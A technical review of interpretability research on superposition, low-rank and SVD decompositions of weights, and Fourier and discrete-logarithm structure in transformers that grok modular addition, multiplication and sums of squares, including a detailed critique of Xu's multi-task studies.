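The limit on features grows roughly as n², the number of weights in an n × n matrix. For logical ANDs of pairs of inputs, Adler and Shavit also give a construction with about √m′ log m′ neurons, close to their limit. The exponent of 1.5 applies to a harder problem, in which later layers must keep computing on noisy results. These formulas describe how capacity grows in very wide networks, but they omit constants, so they are a poor guide to whether a particular set of circuits fits in 256 neurons.

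### The dispute over compressed computation

In all of these constructions, people choose the weights. It has been harder to show that training can find similar solutions. In 2025, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a toy model, called compressed computation, that seemed to have learned one. It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, most of which are zero at any one time. For each input xᵢ, the model must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and a residual connection supplies the xᵢ term. Computing 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignoring the rest would give a loss of 0.083 per feature, but the trained model reached about 0.06.

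*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) traced this advantage to the residual connection. The model represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Because these directions are not exactly orthogonal, the connection mixes a little of the other inputs into each one. The neurons' real target is therefore ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M compensates for the mixing.

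When Bhagat and colleagues made M smaller, the advantage shrank, and without M it disappeared. They also tested whether the mixing only helped training find a good solution that would then work without it. When they trained a model with M and then continued its training without M, the loss immediately rose to the level of the simple 50-neuron strategy or higher. They haven't fully explained how the model uses M, but the evidence is strong that it doesn't compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

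*Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) removes the residual connection and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The network then computes all 100 functions about equally well, whereas with squared error it computes only half of them. Errors of 1 and 0 have the same total squared error as two errors of 0.71, but twice the total fourth power, so the new loss favours spreading the error evenly. Every other exponent above 2 that was tested had the same effect.

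In the resulting network, each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons. These sets overlap, and the output weights nearly invert this code. The researchers replaced the weights with a version that keeps the learned sets but has only three adjustable numbers, which raised the loss by only 13%. A hand-designed code with the same three numbers did about as well. This makes the modified model, unlike the original, a convincing example of computation in superposition.

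The small sets of neurons resemble those that *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts, but they appeared without the noise that the prediction relies on. In a preliminary experiment in that post, one-layer networks learned sparse connections to their neurons only after noise was added to the inputs. Those networks were trained on squared error, which may explain the difference. Neither experiment tests the hardest part of the construction, since its largest errors appear only from the second layer onward.

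### What this implies for the arithmetic transformers

Xu's three operations don't satisfy the sparsity condition for putting whole tasks in superposition. All three are active on every input, so z = T = 3, and any interference between them is always present. The trunk could still superpose the different answers within one operation, since no two occur together. The operations might also be able to overlap somewhat without causing errors, because a head only needs to give the correct answer the highest score.

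The residual stream has 128 dimensions in the small and medium models and 256 in the large one, so an equal share is 42 or 85 dimensions per operation. The MLP layers are twice as wide, which leaves 85 or 170 neurons per operation. The inputs and intermediate results need room as well as the final answers. If each operation needs 64 dimensions, the subspaces must overlap at width 128 but could be orthogonal at width 256.

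Xu doesn't report how many dimensions each operation needs at any layer, and the measured overlaps of 0.06 to 0.12 don't show whether the operations run out of dimensions. If the overlaps come from ten directions per operation, the three subspaces need only 30 dimensions and would fit even in a crowded layer. The overlaps also hardly change when the width doubles from 128 to 256, so they don't suggest that limited width causes them.

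Training times are ambiguous too. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, networks trained on one of these operations passed 95% test accuracy within 5,000 steps, while the three-task network with the same trunk took more than three times as long on every operation. Competition for room in the shared trunk could cause this delay, but so could other effects of training on three losses.

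The main study describes the trunk's encoding as a form of superposition that extends to entire weight matrices, while Xu's companion study rejects superposition as an explanation. Superposition in the usual sense requires a network to use more directions than it has dimensions. Sharing matrix entries is not enough, because tasks that share every entry can still use orthogonal directions.

In the companion study, Xu reports that the main direction of the training path accounts for 70–94% of its variance with one task, 55–77% with two and 49–65% with three, and suggests that each added circuit needs more dimensions. This evidence is indirect because these are dimensions of a path through weight space, and the finished network may use a different number of activation directions. The percentages also seem to depend on the method, since the main study reports 90–97% for three-task networks.

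Xu also doesn't report which MLP neurons each operation uses. One could test this by replacing each hidden neuron with its average value, one at a time, and recording the change in each operation's loss. The smallest model has only 512 of these neurons and 9,409 possible inputs, so the test would take little compute. If most neurons each mattered to only one operation, one could divide the MLP weights among the operations by sorting the neurons. If most mattered to all three, one could then shift the hidden layer along one operation's directions, just before the nonlinearity, and measure how much the other two heads' scores change.

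## Factorising the weights without task labels

Suppose someone has a network's finished weights and nothing that links them to tasks. One can write a weight matrix W of rank r as UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each. Every column of U, together with its partner in V, forms one rank-one part of W. But for any invertible r × r matrix R,

UVᵀ = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ),

so the columns of UR and the rows of R⁻¹Vᵀ form another r parts with the same sum. Leaving aside rescalings that don't change the parts, this gives r² − r numbers to choose freely, or 16,256 for a matrix of rank 128. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* points out that even a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, although it is needlessly long and its pieces mix several functions. The weights alone don't determine their parts, so every method adds a constraint that picks one answer. It finds the tasks only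 if the tasks happen to satisfy that constraint.

### When SVD recovers the tasks

SVD requires the parts to have mutually orthogonal read directions and mutually orthogonal write directions. Suppose W = W_A + W_B, where tasks A and B use orthogonal subspaces on both sides. Take the SVD of each task's matrix separately:

W_A = α₁p₁q₁ᵀ + α₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

W_B = β₁s₁t₁ᵀ + β₂s₂t₂ᵀ + …

The write directions p₁, p₂, … are orthogonal to each other because they come from one SVD, and orthogonal to s₁, s₂, … because the tasks write to orthogonal subspaces. The same argument applies to the read directions. Together, these parts therefore form an SVD of W.

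If the non-zero singular values all differ, W has only one SVD, apart from the signs of the vectors, since flipping the signs of both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged (*SVD-ViT*, 2026). An algorithm that computes the SVD from W alone must then return the same rank-one parts, each of which belongs to one task. Equal singular values within a task don't affect this separation, because any mixture of that task's parts still belongs to it. When a singular value of task A equals one of task B, the algorithm may return mixtures of the two tasks, such as the diagonal split of the identity matrix.

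Orthogonality on both sides is also necessary, because if every singular part served a single task, summing each task's parts would give matrices orthogonal on both sides. Even when SVD separates the tasks, it doesn't label the parts, so finding out which ones belong together still requires testing them on the tasks.

The earlier two-by-two matrix with rows (1.06, 0.35) and (0.61, −0.61) doesn't meet the condition, because its tasks' write directions are 60° apart. Its SVD has one part of strength 1.22 that reads (1, 0) and another of strength 0.71 that reads (0, 1), each an even mixture of the two tasks' read directions. Truncating to rank one keeps 75% of the squared norm (the sum of squared entries), since 1.22² is 1.5 and the total is 2. But both tasks then produce the same output, (0.75, 0.43), the average of the correct outputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), because the discarded part contained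 all the difference between them.

How badly SVD mixes two tasks depends on how close their strengths are. Let each task have a single part, with strengths 1 and s, orthogonal read directions, and write directions whose cosine is c. The read directions that SVD finds then differ from those of the tasks by an angle φ, where

tan 2φ = 2sc / (1 − s²).

With c = 0.1, the angle is 4° if s = 0.5 but 22° if s = 0.9. When the strengths are equal, as in the two-by-two matrix, any nonzero overlap gives an angle of 45°. A matrix of width 128 has 128 singular values between zero and the largest, so neighbouring values typically differ by less than 1% of the largest. At s = 0.99, a cosine of 0.01 rotates the directions by 22°.

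SVD should therefore be expected to mix parallel tasks such as Xu's, which can be separate on the write side without reading different directions.

### Constraints on signs and on neurons

Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries in either factor, so parts can add to each other but never cancel. This can remove the ambiguity. Suppose each part has one output neuron that no other part writes to and one input neuron that no other part reads. Then UR stays non-negative only if R has no negative entries, and R⁻¹Vᵀ stays non-negative only if R⁻¹ has no negative entries. Both conditions hold only if R does no more than reorder and rescale the parts.

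However, trained weights include both positive and negative values. Factorising their absolute values would erase the difference between the two tasks in the example, because the read directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) differ only in a sign. Factorising the positive and negative weights separately would split task B's single part, with rows (0.35, −0.35) and (0.61, −0.61), into two parts, which another step would then have to rejoin.

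Clustering groups neurons that have similar weights or strong connections to one another, then treats each group as a part. It can find tasks that use separate neurons, but not tasks that share neurons and differ only in direction. It also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads or writes it, changes the entries of those matrices but not the network's function (apart from details of normalisation), so clusters of residual-stream coordinates mean little. Neurons inside an MLP block are a better target because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately.

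Xu's two studies report no test of either method. The claim that no static factorisation isolates the tasks goes well beyond the factorisations Xu tried.

### Singular vectors in language models

Several recent papers interpret the singular vectors of pretrained models without task labels. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the output matrix, which turns a language model's final activation into a score for every word or word fragment. Each singular component raises some scores and lowers others, and the most affected words suggest what the component does. Finding these words requires no input data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets attention heads in CLIP similarly, treating each pair of singular vectors as a direction the head reads and a direction it writes.

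*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses text only to interpret the directions, not to find them. It takes the top three singular vectors for the query, key, value and output of every head and treats the two signs of each as separate features, which gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. It then generates an explanation of each feature from the 16 examples that activate it most strongly in five million tokens of text. This assumes that a model's features line up with singular vectors, and that the vectors with the largest singular values are the ones worth explaining.

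Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, examine when features line up in this way. A head attends from one position to another when rᵀΩs is large, where r and s are the activation vectors at the two positions and Ω = W_QᵀW_K combines the head's query and key matrices. They decompose Ω rather than W_Q and W_K separately. This is sensible because multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix R and compensating in W_K changes the singular vectors of both matrices but leaves Ω and the head's behaviour unchanged.

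In one of their toy models, 100 features share a 50-dimensional space, and the head has to attend whenever one of 20 particular pairs of features is present. After training, the singular vectors of Ω lined up with the features in all 20 pairs. SVD can only recover the pairs this way if their features are nearly orthogonal and the singular values differ. Training made the features nearly orthogonal, probably because the model also had to reconstruct its features and overlaps cause reconstruction errors. The singular values differed because the experiment gave the pairs different target strengths, from 26 down to 7.

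Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for most of its attention. They examined Pythia-160M and GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to choose the right name. In Pythia, one to four singular vectors per head were typically enough to do this. This count favours the hypothesis, because counting stops as soon as the chosen contributions reach the total, even if large negative ones remain. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, attention was no longer concentrated in a few vectors, so the directions themselves matter.

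The largest contributions often came from the components with the smallest singular values, which truncation would remove first. A component's singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses that component on a given input.

A head could use the same feature for many tasks, so aligned features don't show that the tasks are separated. *Beyond Components* (2025) comes closer to showing separation. According to Franco and colleagues, it shows that one attention head can carry out several independent computations, and that intervening along single singular directions can activate or suppress them.

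The choice of what to decompose also matters. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) split each matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately. They scored a write direction by the share of the squared length of the matrix's actual output that lies along it, minus the share along a random direction. For the output matrix of the MLP in layer 12, directions from blocks scored 0.122 on average, compared with 0.015 for directions from the whole matrix.

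This comparison favours the blocks, however. The default settings give 18 blocks with two directions each. Thirty-six directions from the whole matrix are mutually orthogonal, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 or average more than 0.028. Directions from different blocks have no such limit, and many blocks may contain the same strong direction. The blocks also group neurons by their position in a list, which has no significance for the network.

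### Truncating each matrix in the arithmetic networks

Xu instead used SVD to see how much of each matrix the arithmetic networks need. For every matrix in the trunk, Xu subtracted the initial weights from the final ones to get the change ΔW, kept only the components of ΔW with the largest singular values, and added them back to the initial weights. The task heads and the starting vectors kept their final values. With 64 components per matrix, the average accuracy over the three operations was as follows.

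| Weight decay | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.3% | 86.9% | 74.2% |
| 0.2 | 60.6% | 66.0% | 75.3% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 37.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 28.5% | 19.2% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

Xu's introduction gives a mean accuracy of about 1% for this test, which is no better than guessing. That agrees with the companion study, where accuracy at rank 64 was 0.8–1.1%, but not with the table. In seven of the table's fifteen settings, the truncated network still answered more than 60% of pairs correctly, even though rank 64 is only half of the full rank in the smaller models and a quarter in the large one.

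Truncation tests only reconstruction, whatever the resulting accuracy. A test of separation would remove the singular parts one at a time. The small model has 12 trunk matrices with 128 parts each, so this would take 1,536 evaluations, which is very little compute for a network of this size.

The test is also a flawed measure of reconstruction, because it truncates the *change* in the weights, ΔW. The initial weights are random, and at a decay of 1.0 each training step multiplies what remains of them by 0.999. After 25,000 steps, their direct contribution has shrunk by a factor of about 10¹¹, so almost none of it remains in the final weights. ΔW is therefore the final matrix minus an entire random matrix, and would have full rank even if the final matrix had rank one. Every part of ΔW that truncation drops puts some of the initial noise back into the network.

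Xu's measurements fit this explanation. Capturing 90% of the squared norm of ΔW took 44–52% of the full rank on average, and capturing 99% took 77–80%. Random matrices would need about 56% and 82%, assuming each layer has four square attention matrices and two MLP matrices that are twice as long in one dimension as the other. The singular values of ΔW are therefore spread out almost as much as those of random matrices.

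This doesn't prove that the final matrices have low rank. Truncating them directly would settle the question. Xu's companion study suggests the two tests could give different results, because it examines the query and key matrices themselves and finds that one singular value separates from the others around the time a network groks.

The initial weights may also explain why truncation does more damage at higher decay. Xu found that the singular values of ΔW have almost the same distribution at every decay setting, and concluded that stronger decay pushes the important information into the parts of ΔW with smaller singular values. But stronger decay tends to leave smaller final weights. Suppose truncation drops 10% of the squared norm of ΔW, and the initial and final matrices are unrelated. If their norms are equal, the error is 20% of the final matrix's squared norm. If the initial matrix's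 norm is twice the final matrix's, the error is 50%. The same truncation can therefore do much more damage to a network with small weights, even if the information is stored in the same place.

### Stacking the matrices

In a second test, Xu looked for structure shared between matrices. He flattened the change in each trunk matrix into a row, padded the shorter rows with zeros, stacked the rows and took the SVD. Accuracy was between 1% and 11% with half of the components, and returned to normal with all of them, which reproduce the original weights exactly.

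This kind of SVD needs few components only if the rows are close to being multiples of a few common rows. At rank one, every matrix would have to be proportional to every other, entry by entry. There is no reason to expect this of a query matrix in one layer and an MLP matrix in another. When the shapes differ, the flattened entries also don't correspond by row and column. The first row of a matrix with 256 columns is aligned with the first two rows of a matrix with 128 columns.

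Unrelated matrices of this size are nearly orthogonal when flattened. If they were exactly orthogonal and had different norms, each component would be one whole matrix. Keeping half of the components would then keep the changes to the six largest matrices in the small model and return the other six to their random initial values. No trained network should be expected to remain accurate after that. In the large model at a decay of 0.1, accuracy was 48% with 20 of the 24 components and 99% with all 24. Xu takes this drop as evidence that the correlations between matrices are hidden from static methods, but resetting a few matrices would have much the same effect.

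Stacking makes more sense when the entries correspond. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared the same layer across many separately trained models, including about 500 adapters (small sets of added weights) for the language model Mistral-7B. They report that a few directions capture most of the variation in each layer. Models trained on different tasks share these directions but differ in their coordinates along them. The method needs separate models, which a single multi-task network doesn't provide. Their theoretical argument applies to models fine-tuned from the same starting weights, but they trained several of their collections from scratch.

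### Pruning and scaling

In the companion study, Xu tried two other ways of shrinking the change from training. In one, Xu kept the largest half of the change's entries and set the rest to zero, which returns those weights to their initial values. The kept entries held 99.3% of the squared norm, but accuracy fell to chance and began to recover only when Xu kept 80% of the entries.

The other test was the 5% rescaling that cut accuracy to about 1%. Xu counts this as another failed compression, but rescaling keeps all the singular directions of the weight change and their relative strengths. This fragility weakens the inference from every other test, because if a 5% rescaling also ruins the network, its failure under truncation or pruning is weak evidence about rank.

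### Directions from the training path

The only method that restored the arithmetic networks efficiently uses copies of the weights saved throughout training. Xu subtracted the initial weights from each copy, took the SVD of the differences and projected the final change onto the leading components. With five components, accuracy was between 93% and 99%. Xu concludes that the training path reveals correlations that no static decomposition of the final weights can find.

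However, each component has as many entries as the model has weights. For a network of 315,427 weights, five components take up about 1.6 million numbers, so this isn't compression in the usual sense, although Xu calls it "a dramatically compact representation". A static method does better, using only the initial and final weights. The difference between them is a single direction in weight space, and adding it to the initial weights restores the trained model exactly.

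A path that a few components can describe isn't necessarily special either. Suppose every training step went in an independent random direction, in a space with far more dimensions than there are saved copies. For evenly spaced copies, component number k would then account for a share of about

8 / (π²(2k − 1)²)

of the path's squared distance from its start. The first component would hold 81%, the first three 93% and the first five 96%, and they would hold the same shares of the final change. In Xu's networks, the first component holds 90–97% and the first three more than 96%. These paths are more concentrated than a random walk, but that could simply be because the weights settle down towards the end of training, so that many of the saved copies are nearly the same.

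Restoring 99% of the original accuracy took 3 to 16 components in most settings, but more than 30 in two settings of the large model. Xu attributes most of the extra components to the sum of squares, which levelled off at about 97% of its original accuracy, while addition and multiplication needed only three to five components. This doesn't fit well with Xu's claim that every component serves all three tasks. Xu reports individually removing only the first three components, and some of the later ones may matter mainly to the sum of squares.

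Even the damage from removing the first three components is hard to interpret. Removing the first undoes most of what training did, which would explain why every operation fails. In one of the companion study's three-task runs, the second and third components held 4% and 2% of the path's squared distance. Removing 4% of the squared norm of the final change would alter that change by 20% of its length, and removing 2% would alter it by 14%. Errors of that size in any direction might ruin all three operations.

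The companion study's figures show that size isn't all that matters, however.

| What happens to the change from training | Squared norm of the error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by 0.95 or 1.05 | 0.25% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Reduced to five path components | 0.5–0.7% | 96–100% |
| Reduced to its largest 50% of entries | 0.7% | about 1% |
| Reduced to one path component | 6–8% | 10–57% |

The two rows on path components come from three-task runs at decays of 0.5 and 1.0, and their errors are shares of the whole path rather than of the final change. The other two rows may come from networks with only two tasks. With those caveats, errors of similar size have very different effects, so Xu's path components seem to preserve something important. But there is no control that adds random errors of the same size to the finished weights, so one can't tell whether the path components are unusually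 good directions to keep or scaling and pruning are unusually harmful.

The table also contradicts some of the companion study's text. Xu writes that the first component contributes nothing to generalisation, and that accuracy stays near chance until a critical number of components is reached. But at a decay of 1.0, one component alone gave 20% accuracy on addition, 37% on multiplication and 48% on the sum of squares, compared with 1% for guessing. Adding the second component reduced all three to between 5% and 9%, and adding the third raised them to between 74% and 95%.

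The few directions that describe the path also aren't enough for training. When Xu removed 10% of the part of each gradient that lay outside these directions, neither a two-task nor a three-task network grokked in the time allowed. With 50% removed, the two-task network grokked late, but the three-task network didn't grok at any higher level tested. Each version was run with only one random seed, so the two-task result at 50% could be due to chance.

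### Is the encoding holographic?

Xu combines these findings into the holographic encoding principle: what a network learns is low-rank in the space of learning directions but full-rank in each weight matrix. Xu compares the learning path to a short blueprint and the weights to the millions of bricks in a building.

Training can follow a low-dimensional path and still produce full-rank weights, because the dimension of the path and the rank of the matrix measure different things. Suppose training moves a 128 × 128 matrix in a straight line from zero to the identity. The path is one-dimensional, since every point on it is a multiple of the same matrix, but the matrix has rank 128 everywhere except at the start. Both facts would hold even if each of the 128 singular components served only one task. A low-dimensional path to full-rank weights therefore doesn't show whether tasks are separate,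 and we need no special principle to explain it.

The name is also misleading. Half of a hologram still shows the whole image, only less clearly. In Xu's networks, removing half of the components usually destroys most of the accuracy, so the weights aren't redundant in the way a hologram is.

Xu also makes the stronger claim that every singular component of every weight matrix contributes to all three operations. Neither truncation nor stacking tests this, because both remove many components from many matrices at once. The claim might be true, since SVD readily mixes parallel tasks, but it would then be a fact about the directions SVD produces. Another factorisation of the same matrices could still separate the operations.

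Xu also suggests that low-rank fine-tuning may fail for networks that have grokked, because these networks use the full rank of each matrix. However, LoRA, the most common method, adds a low-rank change to weights that are already trained, whereas Xu measured changes from random initial weights, which training had to remove almost entirely. A network could need a full-rank change to learn arithmetic from scratch but only a low-rank change to adapt to a new task afterwards.

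## Using the mathematics of the tasks as the basis

SVD picks directions without taking the network's task into account. For modular arithmetic, one can instead pick them based on the operation. Each operation has its own natural set of waves, and a matrix that looks like noise when written in one set can be very simple in another. This method requires the trained weights and an understanding of the task, but no training history.

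### Addition as rotation

Place the numbers 0 to 96 around a circle, 3.7° apart. Adding two numbers modulo 97 then means adding their angles. For example, 50 sits at 185.6° and 60 at 222.7°, and the total is one full turn plus 48.2°, which is the position of 13. A network can store an angle u as the pair (cos u, sin u) and add two angles with the identities

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

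sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v.

To score a possible answer, the network can take the cosine of the difference between the total angle and that answer's angle, which is largest for the correct answer. One circle leaves little margin. If the correct answer is 13, it scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998. A circle of frequency k places consecutive numbers k times as far apart. Scores from different frequencies all peak at the correct answer, and they partly cancel elsewhere when the network adds them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that averaging over all frequencies gives exactly 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. A network can use far fewer frequencies, since the correct answer only has to score highest.

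*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The embedding table has 128 columns, each with one value for every number from 0 to 112. A Fourier transform writes each column as a sum of cosines and sines, and combining the columns gives the strength of each frequency. Only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later layers used five of them.

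The same transform works on the output side, where the waves run over the possible answers. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the last two matrices to get the map from MLP neurons to scores. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this map with an error below 0.55% of its norm. The map has 113 rows and 512 columns, but its rank is effectively 10, and each of the ten parts has a known role.

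They also tested the explanation by removing frequencies. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed the other 95%.

### What later work changed

Later work supports the circular embedding more than it supports the account of how the network uses it. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two kinds of circuit that start from the same circles. A "clock" circuit computes the angle of the sum, as above, which requires multiplying entries of the two embeddings. A "pizza" circuit adds the two embedding vectors. The resulting vector points halfway between them, but its length depends on how far apart they are, so later layers must account for that dependence.

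A good fit to the waves doesn't show which circuit a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock algorithm's waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial scores built from the pizza algorithm. A better test is to add the pizza algorithm's functions and measure how much the fit improves. Adding them raised the explained variance by 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza scores, but by at most 0.12 percentage points for the paper's trained networks.

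The number of frequencies also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that MLPs with one hidden layer use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights of ReLU MLPs are closer to square waves than to smooth ones. An ideal square wave has only 81% of its energy (the sum of its squared values) at its main frequency, so the Fourier transform makes such weights look more complicated than they are. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the random initial weights determine which frequencies each network adopts, so two networks trained on the same task can use different ones.

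### Multiplication in logarithms

Multiplication looked much messier at first. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) applied the same transform to a network trained to multiply modulo 97. They found that every frequency was about equally strong and that the cosine components were stronger than the sine components.

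However, these waves follow the order of the numbers, which matters for addition but not for multiplication. For example, the powers of 3 modulo the prime 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat, so every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm to base 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
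| cos(60° × logarithm) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 6. These logarithms are also 4 and 5, and their sum, 9, leaves 3 when divided by 6. 3 is the logarithm of 6, which matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The bottom row looks irregular because the columns are not in order of logarithm. In that order, its values form an ordinary cosine: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5.

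Modulo 97, the powers of 5 run through all 96 nonzero numbers, so multiplication becomes addition modulo 96. It doesn't matter that 96 isn't prime. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) treats addition for any modulus, and for more general groups. (An even modulus does have one odd case. At frequency 48 the wave only alternates between 1 and −1, so it takes up one direction instead of two.)

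If a network learns a separate vector for each number, its inputs carry no information about numerical order. For such a network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 and adding modulo 96 are the same task with different labels. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), both MLPs and transformers grokked multiplication modulo 97 sooner than addition.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) used logarithms to write down weights that multiply, after an unsuccessful attempt in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) then found the logarithmic waves in a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero. The embedding's frequency concentration was 0.07 with ordinary waves and 0.58 with logarithmic ones, on a scale from 0 (all frequencies equally strong) to 1 (as concentrated as possible). Frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out.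 Of the 512 MLP neurons, 496 had more than 85% of their energy at a single logarithmic frequency, while none had that much at a single ordinary frequency.

Nguyen used ordinary waves with period 112, but the correct period for addition modulo 113 is 113. The Gauss sum below implies that the correct waves would also give a flat spectrum, so the conclusion still holds. The same mechanism appeared for ten primes, and in about 80% of training runs modulo 113.

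The logarithms also explain the excess of cosines that Furuta and colleagues saw. Modulo 97, a logarithmic wave of even frequency has the same value at x and −x, so ordinary cosines are enough to build it, while a wave of odd frequency changes sign and needs only sines. A network that relies mostly on even frequencies would therefore show a cosine bias, and three of the four frequencies in Nguyen's network are even. Such a network still needs at least one odd frequency, because even frequencies give ab and −ab the same score. In Nguyen's network, only frequency 47 distinguishes those two answers.

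Zero might also contribute. It has no logarithm, and a vector that singles out zero adds equally to the cosines at all frequencies. Only 193 of Xu's 9,409 pairs contain a zero, but a network still has to handle those pairs separately. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder version of this problem, multiplication modulo 165, where many numbers besides zero have no inverse. They sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Within each class large enough to analyse, a small share of the frequencies held over 94% of the embedding's energy.

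### How far the two sets of waves overlap

If a shared embedding uses ordinary waves for addition and logarithmic waves for multiplication, how separate are they? It helps to combine each cosine and sine into one complex number. The ordinary wave of frequency k is ω^(kx), where ω is the point 1/97 of a turn around the unit circle. Let ψ(x) be a logarithmic wave that isn't constant, with ψ(0) = 0. Their inner product has the size of the Gauss sum

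G = Σ ψ(x) ω^(kx), over x = 1, …, 96, with k ≠ 0.

To find |G|², multiply G by its complex conjugate, which gives a double sum over x and y. Substituting x = ty and using ψ(ty) = ψ(t)ψ(y) turns this into

|G|² = Σₜ ψ(t) Σᵧ ω^(ky(t − 1)).

The inner sum is 96 when t = 1 and −1 otherwise. Since ψ(1) = 1 and the values of ψ add to zero, the total is 96 + 1 = 97. The size of G is therefore √97 for every pair of frequencies. The ordinary wave has length √97 and the logarithmic one √96, so the normalised inner product is 1/√96, or about 0.10.

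Five frequencies of each kind, excluding the special frequency 48, give two sets of ten directions. Their overlap is 100 × (1/96) / 10 = 10/96, or 0.104. All these waves sum to zero over the 97 numbers, so they lie in a 96-dimensional space, where two random sets of ten directions would have the same overlap on average.

For the prime 7, we can compare the logarithmic cosine from the table and its matching sine with the ordinary cosine and sine. At each of the three frequencies, the squared dot products add up to 7. The spectrum of a single logarithmic frequency therefore looks flat in the ordinary transform, much as multiplication looked to Furuta and colleagues.

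Each task's frequencies should still be easy to identify in mixed weights. Suppose a joint embedding modulo 97 contains five addition frequencies and five multiplication frequencies, all equally strong and in orthogonal activation directions. The ordinary transform would show addition's five peaks at about 11 times the energy of a flat background from multiplication. The logarithmic transform would show the reverse.

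However, this calculation is about functions of one number and doesn't determine where the network represents them in activation space. A network can represent two unrelated functions along the same direction or along orthogonal directions, so the value of 0.10 doesn't explain the similar overlaps that Xu measured between gradient subspaces. The functions also change once the trunk has combined the two inputs. Over all pairs of numbers, a wave in x + y and a logarithmic wave in xy have a normalised inner product of only 1/96.

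### Waves for the sum of squares

The simplest solution for x² + y² is to place each number on the circle at the angle for its square and then add angles as before. *Grokking modular arithmetic* gives explicit weights for any task that adds a function of one input to a function of the other, including this one.

Completing the square shows that a wave in x² has a normalised inner product of 1/√97 with every ordinary wave, so its ordinary spectrum is flat too. The spectrum contains only cosines, since x and −x have the same square. But the answers still combine by ordinary addition, so the output weights should use a few ordinary frequencies. In a network trained on this task alone, Furuta and colleagues found both an embedding biased towards cosines and a sparse output map. A network that first computed x + y would also need sines in its embedding, so the bias towards cosines is evidence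 against the shortcut through the sum and the product.

Waves in x² are less convenient than the other two sets because they aren't orthogonal to each other. There are 96 of them, but functions that treat x and −x alike have only 49 dimensions, so many combinations of these waves describe the same embedding. It is therefore better to look for frequencies on the output side.

### Networks trained on several operations

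Furuta and colleagues also trained one transformer on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97, with a symbol in the input that selects the operation. The network needed more training data to grok all three tasks than to grok one. The researchers analysed its weights only with ordinary waves, and found a few strong frequencies, as in addition, combined with cosine-biased components at all frequencies, as in multiplication. The Gauss sum predicts roughly this pattern of peaks on a flat background, but without the logarithmic transform one can't tell how much of the background belongs to multiplication.

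Their transfer experiments give better evidence about what the operations share. Freezing the embedding from an addition network and training the rest on multiplication hindered grokking, but freezing a random embedding did not prevent it. The overlap calculation suggests why. Ten addition waves contain only about 10% of the squared length of any multiplication wave, whereas a random table with 97 rows and 128 columns lets the next matrix read any function of the number. Freezing the inner layers from either operation and training only the embedding and output matrices sped up learning of the other operation. The inner layers seem to perform the angle addition, while the embedding and output matrices determine what the angles stand for.

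*Learning to grok* (2024) trained models on many modular tasks, which the models had to infer from examples in their input. The models' embeddings form circles when each number is labeled with its logarithm. Even and odd logarithms form separate groups, but the paper doesn't explain why. Nguyen's frequency 56 separates numbers the same way, into squares and non-squares.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* comes closest to using both sets of waves on a network with Xu's three parallel tasks. It takes the leading directions of the weight updates during training, moves the weights slightly along each, and measures how much the activations for each pair of numbers change. In single-task networks, addition's responses were concentrated at ordinary frequencies 25 and 26. For multiplication's leading direction, the share of energy at the strongest frequency rose from 0.05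 with ordinary waves to 0.32 with logarithmic ones. Logarithmic waves made addition's responses less concentrated, so they don't help for every task.

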